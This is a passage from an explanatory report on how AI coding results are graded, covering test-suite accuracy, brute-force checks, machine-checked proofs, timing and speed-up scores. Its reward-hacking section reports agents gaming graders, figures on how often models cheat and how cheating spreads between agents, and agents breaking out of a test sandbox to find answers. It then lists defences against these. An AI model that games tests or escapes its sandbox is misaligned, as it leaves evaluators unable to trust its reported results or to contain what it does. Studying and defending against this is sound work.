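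The expected outputs come from programs that people already trust. He and colleagues run up to eight human solutions and look for two that agree on more than 90% of the inputs. When a problem has several right answers, a model also writes a checker, a program that tests whether an output is valid. For the job-ordering problem, the checker would confirm that every job appears once and comes after the jobs it depends on. AutoCode also covers interactive problems. It introduces small errors into copies of a correct solution, then picks the judging program that accepts the original and rejects the largest number of altered copies.

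Finally, the builders check the suite against programs whose official verdicts they know. *CodeContests+* did this with 1.72 million human submissions, which took more than 300 million program runs. The trial showed that the quality of the tests matters more than their number. The new suite averaged 25 tests per problem and the old one 101, yet the new suite met a given standard of accuracy on over 80% more problems.

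Two teams have since compared several test suites. Zhou and colleagues used 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct, to 7,538 problems. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 problems, and the figures below are for the 1,000 that have a single right answer. CodeContests++ is the CodeHacker team's improved version of CodeContests+.

| Suite | False positives, Zhou and colleagues | False negatives, Zhou and colleagues | False positives, Shi and colleagues | False negatives, Shi and colleagues |
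|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 1.7% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | – | – |
| CodeContests++ | – | – | 3.7% | 4.1% |

The two sets of results are very different. Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs before measuring and left out problems with several right answers, and both choices probably explain much of the drop in false negatives. Removing invalid inputs can also raise the false positive rate, because an invalid input may break every program, including wrong ones that would pass the valid tests. Without invalid inputs, the old CodeContests tests accept about a quarter of wrong programs. But 97% of the HardTests inputs were valid, and its two false positive rates still differ, so the choice of problems and submissions must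 matter too.

The chance that a passing program is correct also depends on who wrote it. In He and colleagues' trials, language models' programs were more likely to be correct if they passed HardTests than if they passed TACO's tests (93% against 88% for GPT-4o). For human programs, the order was reversed (79% against 81%). He and colleagues attribute this to slow programs, which HardTests is especially good at catching. Exceeding the time limit accounted for 30% of the language models' wrong programs but only 15% of the humans'. An evaluator therefore can't apply a published error rate to a new model's score.

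AutoCode has the lowest error rates in trials on programs written by language models. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, with GPT-5 writing the tests, it had 1.3% false positives and 1.2% false negatives, and agreed with the official verdict 98.7% of the time. The paper's abstract compares that 98.7% with 81% for HardTests, but the 81% comes from a different set of 7,538 problems, on which AutoCode's agreement was 91%. AutoCode judged all 33 programs correctly on 86% of the 720 problems, so its errors were confined to the other 14%.

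*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of 456 olympiad and ICPC problems, relied more on people. Its developers at ByteDance and M-A-P collected over 30,000 human solutions, with at least five correct and 20 wrong ones per problem. They then had 67 experienced contestants write tests to break the wrong solutions that automatic tests had missed, until the suites classified every collected solution correctly. The suites may still miss a new model's mistake if none of the collected solutions contains it, because the contestants wrote the tests with those solutions in front of them. The developers recognised this risk and had a team of ICPC gold medallists review every suite.

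Shi and colleagues built an agent, CodeHacker, that automates attacks on individual programs. It reads a program known to be wrong that passes the existing tests, runs it on small inputs to confirm a suspected fault, and then writes a generator for a full-size input that triggers the fault. An attack counts only if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it and the target program fails. These inputs cut the false positive rate of CodeContests+ from about 15% to 4%. As with AetherCode, the 4% is probably too low, because the agent had already worked on many of the wrong programs used to measure it.

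The team also rescored several models with the new inputs, which directly checks the arithmetic above. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6% with reasoning, and from 61.9% to 59.7% without it. With reasoning, the old tests had therefore accepted about 9% of the programs that the stricter tests rejected, compared with about 5% without it. The better version's mistakes were harder to catch, which is a mild form of the problem that could create a false step change. But the gain from reasoning was slightly larger under the stricter tests, at 21.9 points instead of 21.4, so weak tests had not created it.

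Two other models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, swapped places under the stricter tests. Shi and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini is more robust, but the models were 0.2 points apart under both the original and the stricter tests, which is too little to support a ranking.

### How many tests are enough?

A test suite may be able to catch most wrong programs but not the unusual ones. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) measured these two abilities separately with the benchmark TestCase-Eval. It has 500 Codeforces problems from 2024, each with 200 wrong human submissions.

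In the first task, Fault Coverage, a model sees only the problem statement and writes N inputs. Its score is the share of the wrong submissions that fail on at least one of them:

Cov@N = (number of wrong submissions that at least one of the N inputs exposes) / (total number of wrong submissions)

If one input exposes 100 of the 200 submissions and a second exposes 80, including 60 that the first also exposed, then Cov@2 is 120/200, or 60%. In the second task, Fault Exposure, the model gets one wrong program and one attempt to write an input that breaks it. The score is the share of programs broken.

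With 20 inputs, the open model Qwen3-32B covered 95.7% of the wrong submissions, close to the 97.2% that two strong human contestants averaged on a sample of 20 problems. On Fault Exposure, the humans broke 93.3% of the programs, while Qwen3-32B, the best of the 19 models, broke 43.8%. Qwen3-32B broke 52% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21% of those that were too slow. By February 2026, CodeHacker running on DeepSeek V3.2 had a success rate of 65%, but this is not directly comparable with Qwen3-32B's 43.8% because CodeHacker could run the target program and revise its inputs.

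Coverage scores are high because most wrong submissions contain common, easily exposed mistakes. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, deal with the repetition by using a binary matrix. Each row stands for a wrong program and each column for a test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. Their small example looks like this:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
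|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Programs 2 and 3 fail in the same way, so one of them is redundant. Test 3 is also redundant, because its column is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2. That leaves three independent columns, so the matrix has rank 3.

An evaluator needs at most as many of these tests as the rank. Every other column is a combination of the independent ones, so a program that passed all the independent tests would have a row of zeros and would not be in the matrix. The independent tests therefore catch every wrong program in it. Fewer tests may be enough if the aim is only to reject wrong programs. Tests 3 and 4 catch all four programs here, although programs 1 and 2 get the same results on both.

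Luo and colleagues applied this to olympiad and ICPC problems and found that the rank was usually below 20, though it came close to 30 for some problems. They built a smaller benchmark, TC-Bench, from wrong programs that fail in as many different ways as possible, excluding those that fail more than 80% of the tests. The best combination of model and method caught 63% of the wrong programs in TC-Bench. On a sample of 100 problems, one method caught nearly all of the wrong programs in the full collection but only a little over half of those in TC-Bench.

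The rank measures how many of the existing tests are worth keeping. It can't account for a mistake that no one in the collection made, or for an input that no one thought of. Tests can't guarantee that a program is correct on every legal input unless they try them all, which is why some evaluators turn to brute-force comparison or proof.

### Local suites or the original judge

The studies above all calculate error rates as if the official verdict were always correct. That verdict is the best standard available, since experts write the official tests and keep adding to them, but the USACO and AtCoder cases show that the tests have gaps. If a local test catches a real fault that the official tests miss, these studies count the result as a false negative. Luo and colleagues noticed that some programs with an official verdict of "wrong answer" crashed or ran out of time on generated inputs.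 They reran about 3,000 programs while reducing the load on the machine, and the failures persisted, so an overloaded server was probably not the cause and the generated tests had apparently found additional faults.

Evaluators can use secret official tests by submitting a model's programs to the original judge, as the LiveCodeBench Pro team did with Codeforces. *AetherCode*'s developers object that Codeforces forbids automated crawlers on its judging pages and limits how often users can submit. Shi and colleagues call automated testing on public judges impermissible because it slows the service for human contestants. Live contests avoid the problem when the organisers agree to judge a model's programs.

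Evaluations are easier to repeat with a local test suite than with a public judge. The evaluator can keep every input, run old and new models' programs on the same machine, and rescore them all when someone finds a gap in the tests. Generators with fixed random seeds, like those in CodeContests+, produce the same tests anywhere. A public judge may use different tests for an old model's program in January and a new model's program in June, because problem-setters can add tests in between.

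When organisers publish their official tests, evaluators can run them locally, as OJBench and LiveOIBench do, and get most of both benefits. This limits the choice of problems, and OJBench also had to drop problems that need a special checker.

The most useful precaution for a claimed step change is to save the programs that both models wrote, so that an evaluator can run them on the official tests and on a stronger local suite. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) suggests a further check on accepted programs, in which a model searches for inputs that make a program and a trusted solution behave differently. If the gap between the two models remains after these checks, weak tests did not cause it.

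Weak tests are a poor explanation for the biggest contest results. At the 2025 ICPC finals, an official judge accepted OpenAI's programs for all 12 problems. If only nine were correct and the official tests had a false positive rate as high as 5%, the chance that all three wrong programs would pass with one submission each would be about one in 8,000. A single false positive among the 12 is much more plausible, but it would hardly change the result.

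## What can check a solution beyond a fixed set of tests?

A test suite contains only the inputs its builders thought of. An evaluator who doubts an accepted program can compare it with a slower program that is easier to trust, have an expert or another model read it, or ask for a proof that a computer can check. If the model may have tampered with the grader, the evaluator also has to look at how the model passed.

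### Comparison with a brute-force solution

One way to check a solution is to compare it with a brute-force solution to the same problem on small random inputs. A loop generates an input, runs both programs on it, and stops if the outputs differ.

For "Distinct Numbers", the brute-force solution compares every number with every other. Suitable inputs are lists of up to five numbers, each between 1 and 5. There are only 3,905 of these, so the evaluator can try them all. Most of the longer ones contain repeats, unlike lists of random numbers up to a billion, so a program that ignores repeats fails almost at once. A list that exposes a mistake is also short enough to work through by hand.

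*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI's o3 often wrote checks of this kind for itself when a solution was hard to verify, and that this behavior emerged from reinforcement learning without a human-designed procedure. In the printed example, the problem involves a string and two numbers, m and k. o3's brute-force program lists all the candidate answers for a string and a value of m, and the kth entry is the correct answer. A loop generates random strings of one to four letters, using only a's and b's, and compares the fast program's answer with the brute-force answer.

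The check used ten strings and at most three values of k for each, so it made no more than 30 comparisons. If a mistake affected one small input in a hundred, 30 independent comparisons would miss it about 74% of the time, while 3,000 would almost certainly find it. There are only 98 possible combinations of string and m at these lengths, so o3 could have tried them all.

A complete check on small inputs can't show that a program is fast enough. With five numbers, the direct program for "Distinct Numbers" and the sorting program both finish instantly, but only the sorting program is fast enough at full size. The evaluator can time a program on a full-size input, but the brute-force solution is too slow to confirm its answer. Small inputs also don't reveal mistakes that appear only with large values, such as a table with too few slots.

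If o3 misreads the problem statement, its fast program and its brute-force program may both solve the wrong problem and agree every time, which makes the error harder to notice. A reference program written by someone else reduces that risk. When no trusted program exists, an evaluator can compare candidate programs with one another. For o1-ioi, OpenAI ran the model's programs on 256 generated inputs per subtask and grouped those with identical outputs. Such agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a trusted program, because programs from one model can share a mistake.

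A mismatch may also come from the reference. The software verification company Runtime Verification compared a Rust rewrite of some Linux kernel code with the C original on random inputs and found a difference in how they computed a buffer size. This happened because the company had compiled the C code without the kernel's own compiler settings, which define what happens when a number grows too large for its 32 bits. The difference disappeared once it used them.

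### Reading by experts and by models

An expert can show that a method works on every input and is fast enough, which tests on small inputs cannot establish. The sorting solution to "Distinct Numbers" works because sorting puts equal values next to each other in any list, and its step count follows from the number of steps sorting takes. In "Colouring Game", contestants rely on a repeating pattern. An expert would ask why the pattern continues beyond the computed rows, because agreement on short rows does not by itself prove that it does.

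Experts can overlook errors when they read a program, and no study appears to have measured how often they judge incorrect contest programs to be correct. The medallists who read 250 failed submissions for LiveCodeBench Pro already knew from the judge that the programs were wrong, so their task was easier than deciding whether an accepted program is right.

Expert time is also scarce. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects for security flaws, and the model reported 23,019 candidates. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by late May 2026, and no one outside Anthropic had looked at the rest.

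A language model can read far more code, but its verdict is less reliable. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models as judges of 2,686 Java and Python functions. The models were given each function and a description of its task, but no reference solution. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the wrong functions as correct.

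On hard problems, that error rate would make the judge's verdict nearly useless. If 10% of a model's programs are correct and the judge passes all of those plus half of the incorrect ones, it accepts 55% of the programs, and fewer than one in five of those are correct.

GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and newer ones are much better at finding faults. Of the 1,900 Mythos reports that outside firms reviewed, 1,726 (90.8%) were real vulnerabilities and the rest were false alarms. The review didn't measure what share of faults Mythos missed, which an evaluator would need to know to trust a verdict of "correct". The flaws were also security holes in large projects, while most wrong contest programs run normally and print the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies mistakes closer to that kind, which rarely cause the failures that automatic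 tools look for. It compared four ways of using models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

Evaluators can ask the judge for an input on which the program fails, then run the program on that input to confirm the mistake. That way they don't have to trust the judge when it rejects a program, though they still have to when it finds nothing wrong.

### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. For "Distinct Numbers", the specification could require that, for every list of whole numbers, the output equals the number of different values in the list. The proof is a series of logical steps, and software called a checker confirms every step.

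The central step for the sorting solution is a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. Here the invariant is that after the program reads the first i numbers of the sorted list, its counter equals the number of different values among them. This is true at the start, when both are zero. Reading another number keeps it true, because in a sorted list a number that differs from the one before it must be new. At the end, i is the length of the list, so the counter holds the right answer.

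Several languages support such proofs. Dafny passes the logical steps to an automatic solver, though programmers often have to supply the invariants. Verus works similarly for Rust programs. In Lean and Rocq, a person or a model writes the proof and a small core program checks it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A model's mistakes in the proof therefore delay the result but do not produce a false verdict.

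A proof covers every input that the specification covers, including those no tester would think of, but it usually doesn't cover running time. The direct program and the sorting program for "Distinct Numbers" both meet the specification above, so an evaluator would still have to time them or add a limit on the number of steps.

Contest problems are good candidates for proof because their statements are exact. The brute-force solution can serve as the specification. The proof then has to show that the fast program gives the same output as the brute-force one on every legal input, whereas random comparison checks only a sample of those inputs. If the brute-force program is based on a misreading of the problem, a fast program proved equivalent to it will have the same error.

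#### What the benchmarks report

Acceptance by a checker can mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used a method from an earlier paper to have Claude Opus 4.7 solve three sets of fairly simple programming tasks in Dafny. They then looked at what Dafny had checked in the programs it accepted.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
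| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any condition on the result | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a condition tied to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no condition on the result. For those, Dafny had checked, for example, that the program would eventually stop, but not that its answer was right. This is probably mainly because the example in the prompt has no such condition. The last row is also a strict measure, because a program can state a good condition without referring to a separate specification. The table is better evidence that "verified" is ambiguous than that Opus 4.7 cannot write specifications.

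Vempaty and colleagues also built VCG, a system in which every proof refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is too weak. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification but is wrong for the list 5, 3, 7. Some of the failures may have other causes, such as faulty tests.

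Models score low when they have to produce a complete verified program. On 687 LeetCode problems in VeriContest, a benchmark for verified Rust programs, the end-to-end success rate was 7.8% for VCG, 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for Opus 4.7 with a single attempt. VCG also runs on Opus 4.7 but can repair failed proofs, so the difference between their scores does not reflect a difference in the underlying model. Frontier models pass the tests on 60–90% of comparable problems.

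Loops make verification especially hard because each one needs an invariant. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) asked Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o to write C functions that the verifier VeriFast would accept. The models succeeded on 31.4% of programs overall, but on only about 12% of those with loops. Nearly every contest solution has loops. However, the models tested are old by the standards of late 2026.

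#### The falling cost of proof

Proving code correct used to take too much work for most software. For CompCert, a verified C compiler, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

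The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library random inputs and check for crashes, and turned them into specifications. Claude then proved that the test program would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

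EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the result. The proofs cover only 239 entry points into the libraries, and they assume a simplified model of the processor and of Linux. They also show only that the programs do not crash. A solution to "Distinct Numbers" that prints 0 for every list would satisfy such a specification. In the same project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard, which is closer to what an evaluator of algorithms needs.

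Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that people took months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof. Claude wrote a complete version in Lean in 11 days, largely on its own, and a computer checked it. A contest solution is often shorter than a page, so proving one correct may soon take little enough work for routine evaluation, at least where its argument uses well-known mathematics.

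In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification, which sets what to prove and under which assumptions. In their example, Claude Opus 5.5 translated part of Anthropic's own software into Lean and produced 16 sets of fixes. The bugs were real, but the run did not establish that the rest of the code was correct. A proof may also cover only part of a system. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) discusses a bug in a cryptographic system for which engineers had proved strong properties of certain parts.

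If a model writes both the specification and the proof, it can make its task easier by proving something weaker. Axiom, a company that uses agents to write Lean proofs about cryptographic software, automatically checks that the agent has kept to the intended theorem. For an evaluation, the simplest safeguard is for the evaluator to write the specification and prevent the model from changing it.

### Passing the grader without doing the task

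Some incorrect programs pass tests through reward hacking rather than by accident. Reward hacking means earning a grader's approval without doing what the task requires, for example by printing stored answers to known tests or altering the software that calculates the score. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database passed all the tests because none of them checked whether it stored data.

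Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. Each figure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives more rates from the same test, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

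Differences of this size can produce a false step change. Weak tests can do the same if they pass more of one model's wrong programs than another's. Suppose two models can each solve 5% of a set of hard problems. If one cheats successfully on 0.8% of the problems it cannot solve and the other on 8%, their scores are 5.8% and 12.6%. The second score is more than double the first, even though the models can solve the same share of the problems.

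Instructions and the behaviour of other agents also affect how often models cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated. Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected one. This is a risk for any harness in which copies of a model build on one another's attempts, as Google's system did at the 2025 ICPC finals.

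#### Defences

**Isolated grading** keeps the expected outputs and scoring software where neither the model nor its program can read or change them. The model submits its source code, and a separate machine without internet access compiles and runs it. The isolation has to withstand an agent that tries to break out. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

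**Fresh inputs** expose programs that have stored the answers to known tests. The evaluator generates these inputs after the model has finished and uses a trusted solution to find the correct outputs. Fresh inputs would have caught Lorica's database agent only if the tests also checked that the data was still there. On tasks with graded scores, the evaluator therefore has to confirm that a solution meets every requirement before measuring its speed or quality.

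An easy way to find weak graders is to submit programs that do nothing. Crupi and colleagues tried this on CoderEval, a benchmark they used to study model judges. Of the 401 problems whose reference solution passed the tests, 27 had tests that could also be passed by an empty function or one that returned a fixed default value.

**Reading transcripts**, the records of what a model did during an attempt, can reveal cheating that doesn't show in the final program. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a language model read the full transcript of each run and label any cheating. It compared these labels with cheats that people had found by hand, and treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because the labelling model may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat that its own transcript tool reported, and also warns of missed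 cases. Its categories include solution contamination, in which an agent finds information during the task that the evaluators did not mean it to have.

#### Do these rates apply to algorithmic problems?

Gray Swan's rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat on contest problems. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that has to free up space in shared file storage deletes a large file that another team is still using. An agent in that position can damage other people's work or interfere with the scoring, but a model that submits a C++ program to an online judge cannot do either if the judge isolates the program properly.

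The rates are more relevant when a model works on an algorithmic problem inside a harness, with the tests or a reference solution on the same machine. Vaid's 33% comes from conditions closer to these, because the agents only had to pass the visible tests. But Vaid had told them this was enough, whereas a contest judges programs on hidden tests, and a program that fits only the visible examples gets no credit. For a claimed step change on problems graded locally, an evaluator would have to measure the rate directly by reading the transcripts of both models' accepted attempts and rerunning their programs on an isolated machine with new inputs.

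## How are running time and solution quality measured?

Evaluators measure a program's running time in seconds and the quality of its solutions in points, and may convert either measurement into a pass or a fail. Timing errors can change whether a program passes, and the size of the apparent gap between two models can depend on the scoring rule.

### How setters choose a time limit

Problem setters want a time limit that accepts every reasonable implementation of the intended algorithm and rejects slower methods. They usually write solutions of both kinds, time them on the largest inputs, and set the limit between the two results. A limit of twice the expected solution's running time, as in the IOI rules, leaves room for inefficient code.

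The time limit for "Distinct Numbers" is easy to set because, in C++, the sorting program takes a few hundredths of a second and the direct program takes at least 20 seconds. Any limit between half a second and ten seconds would produce the same verdicts. Other problems have a narrower range of suitable limits. Suppose the intended solution takes 0.6 seconds, a slower method takes 1.5, and the limit is one second. The intended solution would fail on a machine half as fast, where it takes 1.2 seconds, and the slower method would pass on a machine twice as fast, where it takes 0.75. An evaluator who copies the original site's limit but uses different hardware can therefore change which solutions pass.

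The programming language matters even more. Python runs plain loops tens of times more slowly than C++. The fast method for "Group Projects" takes 40 million steps, which run in a fraction of a second in C++ but probably take several seconds in Python, over the two-second limit. Some judges allow extra time for slower languages. "Distinct Numbers" finishes in time in Python only because the built-in sorting routine is compiled code. A new model that writes C++ where its predecessor wrote Python can therefore solve more problems without finding better algorithms.

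Compiler settings can change the running time of a C++ program several-fold. For this or a similar reason, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier-CS*, software for running a benchmark of optimisation problems, fixes the compiler's optimisation level and the C++ version.

Machine load adds random variation to running time, because other programs compete for the processor and memory. A program usually has to pass every test, so a small risk of exceeding the time limit on each one can add up. If a program has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit on each of ten large tests, and the delays are independent, the judge will reject it about 40% of the time.

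### A protocol for fair timing

Whether a change of machine affects the result depends on how large a difference the evaluator is trying to measure. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, three benchmarks in which a model must make real software run faster. They reran the human experts' reference changes three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine.

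| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Reference faster than the original code in all 12 runs | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Reference met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |
| Median variation between runs (percentage points) | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

SWE-Perf's timings varied the least, but its typical reference change had almost no measurable effect, so whether it counted as an improvement depended on small variations in timing. SWE-Perf counts only the statistically supported part of an improvement, which makes its figure look smaller. GSO's references usually stayed faster overall, but many failed GSO's own rule because it normally requires a speed-up of at least 1.2 on every selected test.

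A reasonable protocol for comparing two models' programs has five steps.

1. Run all the programs on one machine with the same compiler settings, and reserve processor cores for each run. For SWE-fficiency, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, gave each process its own cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. Scores then varied by less than 0.5% between repeated measurements.
2. Run each program once or twice before timing it. This warm-up loads files into memory, so the first timed run is not unusually slow.
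3. Repeat the timed run. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) uses 30 runs of each program on the same input, and then a statistical test of whether one program is really faster.
4. Report the median. If five runs take 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 2.50 seconds, the mean is 1.31 but the median is 1.02, which is a much better description of the program.
5. Alternate these runs with runs of a reference program, and divide one time by the other. If the machine slows down for an hour, both programs slow down and the ratio stays roughly the same.

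*SWE-Opt* (2026) adds two refinements. It discards a run as an outlier if its distance from the median time is more than a set multiple of the median distance across all runs. It also divides the measured change in speed by the width of the widest confidence interval. If a program seems 3% faster but the interval is 6% wide, the result is 0.5, which is not good evidence of an improvement.

The reference program also helps an evaluator adapt a time limit to a new machine. If the program takes 0.4 seconds on the original judge, a one-second limit is 2.5 times the reference time. On a machine where the program takes 0.6 seconds, the equivalent limit is 1.5 seconds. This conversion is approximate because hardware differences, such as faster memory, help some programs more than others. The evaluator should rerun programs that finish close to the limit and report how many verdicts change.

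### Speed-up scores

Some benchmarks score the speed itself. AlgoTune has 154 tasks from mathematics, computer science, physics and machine learning, such as compressing a file or factorising a matrix. Epoch AI explains that the model edits, runs and profiles its code within a fixed budget for each task, and the harness keeps the fastest version that gives correct outputs. The baseline is an implementation from a widely used library such as SciPy. For each task,

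speed-up = baseline running time / running time of the model's program

AlgoTune then takes the harmonic mean of the speed-ups s₁ to sₙ:

harmonic mean = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

In a January 2026 copy of the AlgoTune leaderboard, o4-mini led with 1.72, followed by DeepSeek R1 with 1.70 and GPT-5 with 1.67. A score of 1.72 means o4-mini's programs took 58% of the baseline time on average. GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5, scored only 1.31, perhaps because the fixed budget paid for fewer rounds of editing. AlgoTune's developers say the models achieved impressive speed-ups on many tasks but did not come up with new algorithms. All of these models date from before 2026.

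A new algorithm that greatly speeds up one program would have little effect on the harmonic mean. Suppose a model makes one program in four 100 times faster and leaves the other three unchanged. The arithmetic mean of its speed-ups is 25.75, but the harmonic mean is 1.33. Making that one program a million times faster would still give 1.33, the same score as making all four programs a third faster.

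In SWE-fficiency, the harmonic mean has the opposite problem. The benchmark has 498 tasks from nine Python projects, including the numerical library numpy. Its baseline is the improvement that a human expert made:

speed-up ratio = model's speed-up / expert's speed-up

If the expert made the software five times faster and the model made it 1.2 times faster, the ratio of the model's speed-up to the expert's is 0.24. A model whose change breaks the project's tests is scored as if it had not sped up the software, which gives a ratio of 0.2 in this example. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score in Ma and colleagues' results, at 0.225, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.157 and GPT-5.2 at 0.148.

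These scores depend heavily on a few bad results. For example, a model might match the expert on 488 tasks but fail to speed up ten other programs, which the expert made 100 times faster. The model's ratio on those ten is 0.01, and its overall score is 498 / (488 + 10 × 100), or 0.33. If its successor makes those ten programs ten times faster, the score rises to 498 / (488 + 10 × 10), or 0.85. That looks like a large step, although the two models perform identically on 98% of the tasks.

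The real leaderboard has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues calculated that the worst ten tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in a submission's score. When they limited the penalty for a very poor result, six of eight submissions changed rank. They also found that at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the expert on 384 of 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks with reliable references. Taking the best of ten submissions favors the models, but the result suggests a much smaller gap between models and experts than 0.225 does.

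### Graded scores when nobody knows the optimum

For many optimisation problems, a checker can confirm that an answer is valid and measure its quality, but nobody can calculate the best possible answer in reasonable time. FrontierCS, a benchmark from December 2025, has 107 algorithmic problems of this kind and 49 drawn from computer science research. Experts created most of the algorithmic problems by rewriting contest problems so that they no longer had a known optimum.

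In one of them, "Treasure Packing", the program chooses how many items to take from each of 12 categories. It has to maximise their total value without exceeding limits on mass and volume. A program that takes longer than one second scores zero. Otherwise,

score = 100 × (program's value − baseline value) / (expert's value − baseline value)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. The baseline comes from a simple greedy program. If the baseline were worth 1,000 and the expert's selection 1,200, a selection worth 1,148 would score 74. GPT-5 did score 74 on this problem. In the invented example, its selection is worth only about 4% less than the expert's, and subtracting the baseline turns that into a gap of 26 points.

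*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave each model the problem statement and a single attempt, with no chance to run code. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best on the algorithmic problems, with a "Pass@1" of 65% and an average score of 29, compared with 95 for human experts. A program passes if it scores above zero, which only requires beating a trivial baseline. Claude Opus 4.5 had a fairly close pass rate of 54%, but its average score of 15 was about half of Gemini's. On the problems they passed, Gemini averaged about 45 points and Claude about 28.

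The gap between 29 and 95 comes partly from how Mang and colleagues built the benchmark. The experts' own solutions usually set the standard for full marks, and reviewers accepted a problem only if the expert's solution was much better than the best model's. A human score of 95 is therefore weak evidence of how close the experts came to the true optimum.

A graded score can also jump because of one design decision. In "Polyomino Packing", the program fits irregular shapes made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. GPT-5 often stored its partial solution as a list of moves, the required output format, but free space is hard to find from such a list. About 30% of its programs were invalid, and the rest scored between 20 and 70. When it was prompted to keep the rectangle as a grid and convert the result to moves at the end, the share scoring zero fell to about 10%, and nearly 80%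 of its programs scored between 80 and 85. The model could already write a good search, so a later model that chose the grid unprompted could gain dozens of points on this problem without being better at search.

Newer results on FrontierCS are much higher, but they use an expanded set of 172 problems and are not comparable with the 11 that GPT-5 scored on the original 107. *AdaEvolve* (2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 61.3 on the expanded set with 50 calls per problem and a procedure that searches for better programs. With one call, GPT-5 averaged 20.6 and scored zero on more than half of the problems. The same model produced both scores, so the gain of about 41 points came entirely from the extra calls and the search.

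### Points, ranks and ratings in heuristic contests

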